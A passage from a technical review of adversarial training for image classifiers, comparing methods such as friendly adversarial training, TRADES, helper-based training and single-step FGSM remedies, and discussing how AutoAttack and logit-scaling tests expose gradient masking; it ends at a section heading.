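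Training with a larger epsilon helped against an attack of 16/255, as expected. But when epsilon exceeded about 0.075, accuracy under the C&W attack fell for both methods while accuracy under PGD rose, so the rise under PGD overstates the gain in robustness. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to a mismatch between the two attacks, since a network that trains on more PGD examples may not learn to resist C&W examples.

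Raising epsilon gradually from zero can also remedy the breakdown, and Ding and colleagues used this to make standard training work at 24/255. An early-stopped attack has a similar effect automatically, because early in training it usually stops well before it reaches the edge of the ball.

This also helps explain the results for a training epsilon of 16/255. If a few small steps are enough to fool the network, the attack stops at the same place whether epsilon is 8/255 or 16/255. If the image is still correctly classified at 8/255, the attack continues beyond that distance. The larger epsilon therefore mostly makes training harder on images that are already robust.

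### Which images can training spare?

Ge and colleagues' experiments support this division between hard and easy images. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they kept a running average of the probability that the network gave to the correct class under attack. After epoch 50, they changed the weight of the TRADES penalty on either the 30% of images with the lowest averages or the 30% with the highest.

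Reducing the penalty on the hard images raised clean accuracy more, and lowered robustness less, than reducing it on the easy ones. Increasing the penalty worked better on the easy images, where it added more robustness and reduced clean accuracy less. Many of the hard images were difficult even for people to recognise, which may be why training the network to be robust on them helps little.

Ge and colleagues use this finding in their method, which ranks all the images and gives easier ones a larger penalty. For training with single-step attacks, the method changes the step size instead, which makes it closely related to early stopping. On CIFAR-10, this raised the clean accuracy of a fast single-step method from 76.13% to 89.22%, while AutoAttack accuracy fell only from 38.94% to 37.27%. However, the baseline is weak because the single-step method collapses during long training, and they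 had to use a checkpoint from before the collapse.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues varied the training perturbation on the images closest to the decision boundary. They defined these as correctly classified images that the network misclassifies after an attack with a perturbation of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit. Reducing the perturbation on these images to 0.8/255, or removing it, hardly changed the robustness of a ResNet-18. Reducing it to 0.8/255 also improved clean accuracy. Making the same changes to all the other images made the network much less robust.

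Both experiments favour a selective attack over a smaller epsilon for all images. Neither directly supports friendly adversarial training, which spares many more images from the full attack than the second experiment did. If few images are within 0.8/255 of the boundary, changing how they are attacked would have little effect. Friendly adversarial training also weakens the attack on an image that the network misclassifies only at 7/255, although the network might be able to learn to classify that image robustly.

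### Helper-based training

A different way to avoid excessive margins is to tell the network where its robust region should end. Helper-based training, which Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli proposed in 2022, adds a third term to the TRADES loss:

$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(f_\theta(x) \,\|\, f_\theta(\tilde{x})\right) + \gamma \, \ell(f_\theta(x^{\mathrm{help}}), \hat{y}), \qquad x^{\mathrm{help}} = x + 2(\tilde{x} - x)$$

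The helper example $x^{\mathrm{help}}$ lies in the same direction from the original input as the attacked input $\tilde{x}$, but twice as far away. Its label $\hat{y}$ is the class that a separate network, trained only on clean images, predicts for $\tilde{x}$.

In the linear example, full PGD moves the input from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.1, 0.9), so the helper example is (-0.3, 1.3). If the separate classifier has weights (2, -1), it predicts -1 at the attacked input, and the helper example gets this label. The first two terms train the model to predict +1 up to (0.1, 0.9), while the third trains it to predict -1 at (-0.3, 1.3). The decision boundary should therefore lie between these two points. Standard adversarial training lacks the third term, so nothing stops the boundary from moving further out than necessary.

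Early stopping limits the training input, whereas helper-based training keeps the full attack and limits the region around it. The 2023 reruns on a WRN-34-10 compare helper-based training with other methods, both with and without weight averaging. This technique averages the network's weights over the later part of training, which reduces robust overfitting. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Clean, averaged weights | AutoAttack, averaged weights |
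|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.88 | 51.35 | 87.02 | 53.98 |
| TRADES | 85.48 | 53.16 | 85.86 | 54.31 |
| Helper-based training | 87.53 | 53.38 | 86.98 | 54.63 |
| ARoW | 87.60 | 52.95 | 87.59 | 55.21 |

Without averaging, helper-based training has about two points more clean accuracy than TRADES and slightly higher AutoAttack accuracy, so it improves the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. The helper-based runs used a penalty weight of 4 instead of 6, which may explain some of the gain in clean accuracy, but the weaker penalty alone should have reduced robustness.

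The advantage is smaller elsewhere. On a ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose by only 0.64 points. On CIFAR-100, it fell by 1.81 points while AutoAttack accuracy rose by 0.35. The benefit on CIFAR-10 was also uneven across classes. In another comparison on that dataset, the lowest class accuracy on clean images was 65.40% with helper-based training and 67.10% with TRADES. Under PGD-10, it was 24.20% with helper-based training and 27.10% with TRADES.

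Weight averaging had a larger effect on robustness than the choice between TRADES and helper-based training. It raised the AutoAttack accuracy of standard training by 2.63 points and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Comparisons between methods are therefore meaningful only if all of the methods use weight averaging or none do.

### Trade-off methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods have shifted from changing how far the attack goes to controlling how the network's output changes during the attack. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that adversarial training already learns hard examples too well. After standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, they compared the class scores for each clean test image with those for its attacked version. The scores changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed.

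Wang and Liu conclude that the network has become too insensitive on the hard images and that the boundary is in the wrong place, but their measurement has a simpler explanation. An image near the boundary needs only a small change in scores to be misclassified, so successful attacks would tend to involve smaller changes even if the network had not learned those images too well.

Their method, robust perception adversarial training (RPAT), adds a penalty to an existing training loss. With their default setting, the penalty is proportional to

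$$\left\| z\left(\frac{x + \tilde{x}}{2}\right) - \frac{z(x) + z(\tilde{x})}{2} \right\|^2$$

where $z$ is the vector of class scores. It is zero when the scores at the midpoint are the average of the scores at the two ends, as they always are for a linear classifier. The penalty therefore discourages sudden changes between the clean and the attacked input but does not limit the total change.

In three runs on a ResNet-18, RPAT raised the clean accuracy of standard training from 82.92% to 83.20% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 48.00%. It helped less when added to MART, where it lowered clean accuracy from 77.93% to 75.44% and raised AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.33 points.

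The method in *Robust Alignment* reduces the perturbation on images near the decision boundary and adds a penalty based on two randomly altered copies of each image, for instance with different crops. It attacks both copies, blends the results and penalizes differences between the network's prediction for the blend and the blend of its predictions for the unattacked copies. In a comparison against the same baseline as RPAT, the method reached 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% AutoAttack accuracy. On a WRN-28-10, the respective gains over standard training shrank to 0.05 and 0.80 points.

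Wang and Liu combined RPAT with weight averaging and other established techniques on a WRN-34-10 and reached 86.76% clean and 54.97% AutoAttack accuracy. Standard training with weight averaging alone reached 87.66% and 52.65%. With CutMix, which pastes parts of one training image into another, RPAT reached 87.57% and 55.79%. The full combination adds about three points of robustness at almost equal clean accuracy, but RPAT contributes only part of that gain. The competing method ReBAT reached 86.66% and 55.64% with CutMix.

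Both papers rank methods by the mean of clean and AutoAttack accuracy, among other scores. This mean can rise when a method only moves along the trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy. For example, in the copied TRADES results, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 increases the mean of clean and PGD-20 accuracy from 68.9% to 70.8% without changing the method. Neither paper includes friendly adversarial training in its comparison.

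Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) add a small module that scales down some of the network's internal signals. On a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, the module raised PGD-20 accuracy by 9.54 points but AutoAttack accuracy by only 3.00. Clean accuracy fell slightly.

Their test with the module switched off after training helps to explain the difference:

| ResNet-18 | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
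|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.04 | 49.12 | 44.28 |
| Trained with the module, switched off for testing | 85.11 | 51.56 | 46.72 |
| Trained with the module, switched on for testing | 84.37 | 58.66 | 47.28 |

Training with the module improves accuracy under both attacks by 2.44 points. Turning it on during testing adds another 7.10 points under PGD-20 but only 0.56 under AutoAttack. At test time, the module therefore mainly makes PGD less effective, while most of the gain under AutoAttack comes from training with it.

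The baselines in these papers also differ. For standard adversarial training on a ResNet-18, Gonçalves and colleagues report clean accuracy 2.1 points higher and AutoAttack accuracy 2.5 points lower than Wang and Liu do. These differences are as large as most of the improvements, so comparing results from different papers is not a reliable way to rank the methods.

### More training data

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks in these comparisons rely on extra training images. In the 2023 experiments, researchers added either 500,000 real images from the collection 80 Million Tiny Images or a million synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. These are the results for a ResNet-18, in per cent:

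| Training | Extra images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | None | 82.41 | 49.63 |
| TRADES | Real | 87.07 | 53.16 |
| TRADES | Synthetic | 82.61 | 52.82 |
| TRADES with weight averaging and a smoother activation function | Real | 87.67 | 56.24 |
| Helper-based training, with the same additions | Real | 88.98 | 56.40 |
| Helper-based training, with the same additions | Synthetic | 86.09 | 55.44 |

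The real images raised clean accuracy by almost five points and AutoAttack accuracy by three and a half. No setting of $\tau$ or $\beta$ in the experiments above improved both nearly as much. The synthetic images improved robustness almost as much as the real ones but left the clean accuracy of TRADES almost unchanged.

With a larger network, WRN-28-10, and the extra real images, helper-based training reached 91.50% clean and 60.96% AutoAttack accuracy, and ARoW reached 91.57% and 60.91%. Both AutoAttack accuracies are about five points higher than RPAT's best 2025 result, which used no extra images. Papers on the trade-off usually exclude extra data to compare training methods fairly, so their best results are below what a practitioner could achieve.

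Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why extra data helps. In their model, each class is a cloud of normally distributed points in $d$ dimensions. Lower bounds on the ordinary and the robust error differ by an amount that grows with $\sqrt{d}/\log d$, and a number of unlabelled points proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ can close the gap. They present this as support for their penalty, but the penalty uses altered copies of existing images, while the theorem assumes new, independent ones. The theorem is therefore a better argument for collecting more images than for using the penalty.

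## Does robustness from early-stopped attacks survive stronger attacks?

Most of the robustness from early-stopped attacks survives stronger attacks on the few networks that researchers have tested. On the main public leaderboard, the network from the friendly adversarial training paper keeps 53.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, about the same as a comparable TRADES network. P-SAT, the method that limits the probability gap, comes within about a point of standard adversarial training at the usual epsilon. The evidence for the plain version of friendly adversarial training is weaker, because researchers have measured its robustness only with PGD and similar attacks.

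### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on an image, because anyone can check that the model misclassifies the altered version. PGD-20 can fail even when such an altered version exists, since it tries only about 20 points along a single path through a space with 3,072 dimensions. PGD accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The best estimate comes from running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if all of them fail on it.

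For most adversarially trained networks, the PGD figure is a few points too high. With gradient masking, it can be almost meaningless, because the gradient is zero, random or misleading and PGD misses adversarial examples that exist.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists warning signs of obfuscated gradients. A single-step attack may beat a multi-step one, or a black-box attack, which uses only the network's outputs, may beat an attack with access to the gradient. Random sampling may find adversarial examples that PGD misses, or a larger epsilon may not make the attack more successful. With no limit on epsilon, an attack should succeed on every image, because it can replace the image altogether.

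The robustness from friendly adversarial training survives attacks with more steps. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained with an epsilon of 8/255 has an accuracy of 65.52% under FGSM and 46.13% under PGD-20, and increasing the number of PGD steps to 100 only lowers it to 45.31%.

### AutoAttack's four attacks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy. They designed AutoAttack to avoid both problems without tuning for each new defence.

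APGD-CE keeps the cross-entropy loss but adjusts the step size as it runs. It starts with a step size of twice epsilon and checks progress at fixed checkpoints (after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on in a 100-step run). If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

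**Targeted APGD** also replaces the loss. It uses a version of the difference of logits ratio (logits are the class scores before the softmax):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{k \ne y} z_k}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

The numerator is the margin, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes both by the same factor, so the loss stays the same. The targeted version uses one wrong class at a time, for nine classes, and a slightly different denominator.

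**FAB** searches for the smallest input change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within a fixed distance. It approximates the decision boundary between the correct class and a target class with a flat surface and moves towards it. Each step uses the gradients of the class scores, which can remain informative when the gradient of the cross-entropy has vanished.

**Square Attack** makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help the attack, using up to 5,000 queries to the network. It is usually weaker than the other three, but it uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it.

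Croce and Hein's results show why the mixture is useful. The table compares two well-established CIFAR-10 networks with defences by Atzmon and colleagues (2019) and Xiao and colleagues (2020). The accuracies are in per cent:

| Network | Clean | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
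| TRADES | 84.92 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

Square Attack is the weakest attack on the first two networks, as expected when gradients are informative. On the Atzmon network, it finds far more errors than APGD-CE, which barely works. On the Xiao network, it beats all three gradient-based attacks, and FAB does not fool the network on any image.

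AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Compared with using the best single attack alone, this lowers the number of robust images in the 10,000-image test set by 2 for the TRADES network and by 194 for the Xiao network.

Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, by more than ten points for 13 of them. The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Averaged over 43 networks, robust accuracy under a well-tuned PGD attack was 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.42% with the margin loss. Switching from PGD to APGD while keeping cross-entropy lowered accuracy only to 54.00%.

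A model's accuracy under AutoAttack is still an upper limit on its true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as proof of robustness.

### How scaling the scores changes the gradient

The Atzmon network fools APGD-CE because its scores are very large. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x \ell = -(1 - p_y) \nabla_x z_y + \sum_{k \ne y} p_k \nabla_x z_k$$

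If the network is almost certain of the correct class, $1 - p_y$ and the probabilities of the other classes are close to zero, and so is the gradient. Multiplying every score by a large constant produces this certainty without changing any prediction.

In the linear example, with weights (2, -1) and the input (0.5, 0.5), scaling has the following effect:

| Scores multiplied by | Margin | Gradient of the loss |
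|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (-0.755, 0.378) |
| 10 | 5 | (-0.134, 0.067) |
| 100 | 50 | about (-4 × 10⁻²⁰, 2 × 10⁻²⁰) |
| 1,000 | 500 | about (-10⁻²¹⁴, 7 × 10⁻²¹⁵) |

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one if the computer can represent it. The usual single-precision arithmetic rounds the last gradient to zero, and some software would also round the one before it to zero. PGD then stays at its starting point, although two steps of size 0.1 would be enough to cause an error.

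The logit scaling test checks for this. The attacker multiplies the network's scores by a constant alpha before computing the loss, runs PGD, and tries the resulting images on the original network. Any positive alpha leaves the predictions unchanged, so every adversarial example found this way is genuine. The alpha that gives the lowest accuracy therefore gives the best estimate of robust accuracy.

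Croce and Hein ran a version of this test on the Atzmon network, using 100 PGD steps on 1,000 images. With the original scores, nearly all gradient entries were zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD much more accurate.

With three or more classes, a large alpha can also strengthen an attack, but for a different reason. Suppose the correct class has a score of 2 and the wrong classes have scores of 1 and 0.8:

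| Alpha | Total probability of the wrong classes | Share of the closest rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 88% |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 100% |

At a small alpha, the attack pushes up the scores of both wrong classes about equally. At a large alpha, it concentrates on the closest rival, as an attack on the margin does, but the gradient may become too small to compute. A small alpha therefore helps against an overconfident network, while a large one can help when the scores are close together.

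### Friendly adversarial training under the scaling test

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, applied the test to three CIFAR-10 networks. Their main target was GAIRAT, a method that gives training images different weights and whose accuracy fell when alpha was 10. They included standard and friendly adversarial training for comparison. PGD+ is a stronger attack than PGD-20, with 40 steps from each of five random starting points:

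| Network | PGD-20, alpha 1 | PGD-20, alpha 10 | PGD+, alpha 1 | PGD+, alpha 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79 | 68.63 | 45.80 | 69.30 |

Ordinary PGD-20 fools the friendly-trained network on more than half the test images, so an attack that leaves 68.63% accuracy is missing many adversarial examples. The 68.63% therefore does not show that the network is more robust than it seemed. PGD+ does no better at alpha 10 despite taking ten times as many steps, which suggests that the gradient has become unusable on many images.

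Hitaj and colleagues tried values of alpha from 0.01 to 100, and both networks did worst at 1. A smaller alpha should have lowered the friendly-trained network's PGD accuracy if that accuracy had come from vanishing gradients, as should a larger alpha if the network had the same weakness as GAIRAT. Neither happened, so the test gives no sign of either kind of gradient masking.

Hitaj and colleagues argue that a large alpha affects GAIRAT because it restores vanished gradients, and they cite Croce and Hein's experiment in support. But Croce and Hein divided the scores by alpha, so their result supports making the scores smaller. For GAIRAT, a more likely explanation is that the attack focuses more sharply on the closest rival class.

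An alpha of 10 raised PGD-20 accuracy by 21.8 points for friendly adversarial training but by only 5.9 points for standard training. Training on milder examples may have made the network more confident, so its gradients vanish sooner when the scores grow. This confidence makes PGD with cross-entropy a less reliable test, though it is not a problem in itself.

### Friendly adversarial training on RobustBench

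Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, maintain a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. They restrict it to defences that AutoAttack can evaluate well, which excludes networks with random components or with gradients that are zero everywhere. They also accept results from stronger attacks designed for a particular defence. Both of these networks are WRN-34-10s:

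| Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| From the friendly adversarial training paper | 84.52 | 53.51 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 53.08 |

The first network is probably early-stopped TRADES, not the plain version of friendly adversarial training. The documentation for the *AutoAttack* code (Croce and Hein, 2020) lists the network's originally reported robust accuracy as 54.36%. Zhang and colleagues report exactly this figure for early-stopped TRADES trained with an epsilon of 16/255 and tested with the C&W attack. That version's clean accuracy, 84.39%, is also close to the first network's.

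The robustness appears to be genuine. An ordinary network on the same leaderboard has 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, while an even stronger attack hardly changes the result for the early-stopped network. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) introduced this stronger attack, which records the starting directions that led to errors on a given network and uses similar ones more often in later attempts. It also stops attacking the images that look hardest to attack, which leaves more steps for the others.

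The table shows their results in per cent. The PGD here takes 100 steps in total and uses the margin as its loss. Feature scattering is an unrelated defence, included for contrast:

| Network | PGD | AutoAttack | Adaptive Auto Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stopped TRADES (probable version) | 54.46 | 53.51 | 53.4 |
| TRADES | 54.02 | 53.08 | 53.01 |
| P-SAT | 52.95 | 50.72 | 50.62 |
| Feature scattering | 54.63 | 36.62 | 36.31 |

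Under PGD, all four networks look about equally robust. AutoAttack lowers the feature scattering network's accuracy by 18 points, but the early-stopped network's by only one. The new attack lowers each figure further by at most about 0.3 points.

**Robustness from early-stopped attacks is about equal to that of TRADES.** The early-stopped network is 0.43 points more accurate than the TRADES network under AutoAttack and 0.40 points less accurate on clean images. Croce and Hein also tested the TRADES network with a very slightly smaller epsilon, 0.031 instead of 8/255. These differences are too small to favour either method. The 2023 rerun on a ResNet-18 also found almost no difference under AutoAttack.

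For the plain version, the published attacks give only upper limits on robust accuracy. The lowest accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report are 45.31% for a training epsilon of 8/255 and 48.65% for 16/255. Standard adversarial training reached 51.35% under AutoAttack in the 2023 rerun, so it was more robust than either of these networks can be. The choice of checkpoint could again explain the difference.

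Robustness from early-stopped attacks is lower under AutoAttack than first reported. Zhang and colleagues' headline figure for early-stopped TRADES, trained with an epsilon of 16/255, was 57.12% under PGD-20. AutoAttack lowers that figure by 3.61 points, and lowers the 56.61% for ordinary TRADES by 3.53 points. PGD-20 therefore overestimated both methods by almost the same amount, and the comparison between them hardly changes.

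### P-SAT under AutoAttack

Sitawarin and colleagues used AutoAttack for all their main results, so their comparison does not depend on PGD. PRN-20 is a small residual network, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet with much larger images than CIFAR-10. The accuracies are in per cent, with standard adversarial training first in each pair:

| Dataset and network | Epsilon | Clean, standard / P-SAT | AutoAttack, standard / P-SAT |
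|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | 86.18 / 86.84 | 49.72 / 50.75 |
| CIFAR-10, PRN-20 | 8/255 | 80.67 / 83.99 | 45.19 / 44.54 |
| CIFAR-10, PRN-20 | 16/255 | 63.66 / 66.99 | 23.78 / 22.42 |
| CIFAR-10, PRN-20 | 24/255 | 41.68 / 52.58 | 15.21 / 12.24 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | 60.77 / 62.95 | 24.54 / 24.56 |
| CIFAR-100, PRN-20 | 8/255 | 51.76 / 57.90 | 21.93 / 22.93 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-34 | 16/255 | 49.10 / 72.20 | 28.00 / 31.25 |
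| Imagenette, ResNet-34 | 24/255 | 42.55 / 62.15 | 21.05 / 20.00 |
| MNIST, small network | 0.3 | 98.07 / 99.16 | 85.47 / 92.00 |
| MNIST, small network | 0.45 | 11.22 / 97.87 | 11.22 / 58.50 |

P-SAT has higher clean accuracy in every row of the results table, but its effect on robustness varies. On the small CIFAR-10 network, it is less robust than standard training by 0.65 points at 8/255, 1.36 points at 16/255 and 2.97 points at 24/255. This looks more like trading robustness for clean accuracy than improving the trade-off. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, P-SAT improves both accuracies, by 0.66 and 1.03 points. These differences are small, and the table doesn't include the spread between training runs.

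P-SAT's clearest gains are in settings where standard training does badly. On Imagenette at 16/255, it adds 23 points of clean accuracy and 3 points of robust accuracy. On MNIST at an epsilon of 0.45, the standard network predicts the same class for every input, so attacks can't change its predictions and its clean and robust accuracies are equal. P-SAT keeps 58.50% robust accuracy, while TRADES has 97.36% clean accuracy but 0% under AutoAttack.

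On MNIST, however, P-SAT is less robust than dynamic adversarial training, a curriculum that stops the attack according to how close it is to convergence. Dynamic adversarial training reaches 92.24% at an epsilon of 0.3, slightly more than P-SAT, and 65.71% at 0.45, clearly more.

Whether P-SAT is more robust than TRADES on CIFAR-10 depends on which TRADES network it is compared with. The WRN-34-10 that Sitawarin and colleagues trained with TRADES has 45.83% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost five points less than P-SAT. The TRADES network on RobustBench has the same architecture and reaches 53.08%, over two points more than P-SAT, though its clean accuracy is about two points lower.

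These results are weak evidence about stopping attacks early throughout training, because P-SAT returns to full PGD. On the WRN-34-10, the stepwise schedule raises λ by a third at epochs 30, 40 and 50, so the second half of the 100 epochs uses the full attack. On the smaller network, the last increase comes at epoch 80, so the selected checkpoint could predate the full attack. Sitawarin and colleagues do not say which epoch it came from.

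Friendly adversarial training keeps its attacks short until the end of training, so its AutoAttack results are more direct evidence. Both the RobustBench results and the ResNet-18 rerun appear to use the TRADES version. That version also penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images, so training on early-stopped examples alone may not give the same robustness.

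## When have weaker or reweighted attacks given only apparent robustness?

Single-step training, customised adversarial training and the reweighting method GAIRAT have all produced networks that resist one attack and fail under another. Single-step training can leave a network with no robustness. GAIRAT's networks are about 40% accurate on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, roughly ten points below networks from standard adversarial training. Friendly adversarial training avoids the likely causes of these failures, although one set of published results gives some reason for doubt.

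### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training replaces PGD with the one-step attack FGSM. This takes much less compute and often works well for many epochs. Then accuracy under multi-step attacks may suddenly fall to almost zero, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. This is called catastrophic overfitting. Wei and colleagues point out that robust overfitting, by contrast, lowers robust accuracy gradually.

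Robey and colleagues included single-step training in their comparison of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Training attack | Checkpoint | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Best | 81.96 | 94.26 | 42.64 | 41.56 |
| FGSM | Last | 75.43 | 94.22 | 1.49 | 0.00 |
| PGD-10 | Best | 83.71 | 51.98 | 46.74 | 44.36 |
| PGD-10 | Last | 83.21 | 47.39 | 39.90 | 42.62 |

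The final checkpoint of the FGSM-trained network is almost 19 points more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. This is probably because FGSM uses the correct label to choose the direction of its perturbation, so the altered image can carry information about the label that the network learns to use. The best checkpoint shows the same pattern, so it may already have been changing, although it still had 42.64% accuracy under PGD-10.

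### How one large step misses the errors

FGSM finds the highest loss only if the loss keeps rising in the same direction all the way to the edge of the ball. A network can therefore lower its FGSM loss by changing how the loss behaves between the clean input and the edge. Suppose an attack moves an input a distance $d$ in the direction of the loss gradient, measured in units of 1/255 with an epsilon of 8, and the margin is

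$$m(d) = 1 - 1.25\,d + 0.1875\,d^2$$

| Distance moved | Margin | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.313 |
| 2 | -0.75 | 1.137 |
| 4 | -1.00 | 1.313 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.576 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 0.049 |

FGSM takes a single step from 0 to 8, where the loss is lower than at the clean input. PGD takes steps of 2 and recomputes the gradient after each one. It moves to 2 and then to 4, where the slope has changed sign, so it steps back to 2 and keeps alternating between these two points, both of which are misclassified.

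Training on the FGSM point hardly corrects the errors between the clean input and that point. The FGSM point also gives a much weaker update, because the slope of the logistic loss with respect to the margin is about 14 times as large at a distance of 2 as at a distance of 8.

### A collapse in detail

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights every 100 batches to record how they change during a collapse. In three runs, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

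The directions of the two attacks also diverged, with their cosine similarity falling from 0.82 to 0.00, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. This decline began 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell, and it was visible in measurements taken every 50 batches but not in those taken once per epoch.

Pan also kept a running average of the weights, whose accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 44–46% throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does not reverse the drift.

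The 7.5% may understate the change. Pan's training uses strong label smoothing, which with ten classes keeps the loss above about 1.4 however well the network does. If Pan's measurement includes the smoothing, a small percentage of the total loss could be a large share of the part training can reduce.

Other explanations concern what the network learns. Wei and colleagues found that their measure of features shared between classes dropped sharply during a collapse. This fits their account of robust overfitting, but the loss of these features could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular prediction, and to the shortcuts in unlearnable data. This explanation fits well with the network's accuracy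 being higher on FGSM examples than on clean ones.

### Remedies for single-step training

*SORA* (2026) sorts most remedies into randomisation, regularisation and adaptive step sizes. Their effects are easy to see in the example above:

- **A random start** changes where the step ends. An attack that starts at -4 and moves by 8 ends at 4, among the errors. N-FGSM uses larger noise and does not project the result back into the ball.
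- **Gradient alignment** penalises a difference in direction between the gradient at the clean input and at a randomly altered one, which discourages the bend in the margin.
- **Smaller or adaptive steps** can stop before the edge. One method, FGSM-CKPT, checks several points along the way.

Another approach, prior-guided initialisation, starts each attack from a perturbation stored in an earlier epoch, so successive epochs act a little like successive PGD steps.

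You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the attack alone and change the training loss. They use the fact that cross-entropy is convex in the class scores $z$ to derive an upper bound on the loss at the attacked input:

$$\ell(z(x)) + (z(\tilde{x}) - z(x)) \cdot \nabla_z \ell(z(x)) + \tfrac{1}{4}\|z(\tilde{x}) - z(x)\|^2$$

The last term penalises any large change in the scores, including one that makes the network more confident. In the example, if the two class scores are $m/2$ and $-m/2$, the bound at the FGSM point is 0.275, although the loss there is only 0.049. The clean loss is 0.313, so bending the margin lowers the bound much less than it lowers the loss. The bound still applies only to the point that the attack returns, and it does not reveal the errors at 2 and 4.

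Pan's remedy is to add a weight reset to a single-step method that penalises differences between the scores for clean and attacked images. After each epoch, the algorithm measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the algorithm replaces the weights with their running average. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them.

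The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs. All rows except Pan's come from the *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), and all use a checkpoint chosen on validation images.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM without a remedy | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09 | 21.42 | 16.33 |
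| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 |
| Gradient alignment | 47.99 | 25.37 | 17.87 |
| Prior-guided initialisation | 49.89 | 26.29 | 19.55 |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45 | 27.15 | 20.47 |
| PGD | 44.33 | 21.44 | 17.04 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 |

Single-step training can therefore match PGD training with weight averaging, with about half the computation in Pan's case. A random start alone is unreliable, since its CIFAR-10 result has a standard deviation of 5.33 points across runs.

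Pan's resets are also sensitive to their settings. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%. With a threshold of 10 points, the reset came one epoch later, after the average itself had deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%. Resets also fail to rescue plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The algorithm never triggered a reset on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, so those results come from the underlying training method.

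### Customised adversarial training

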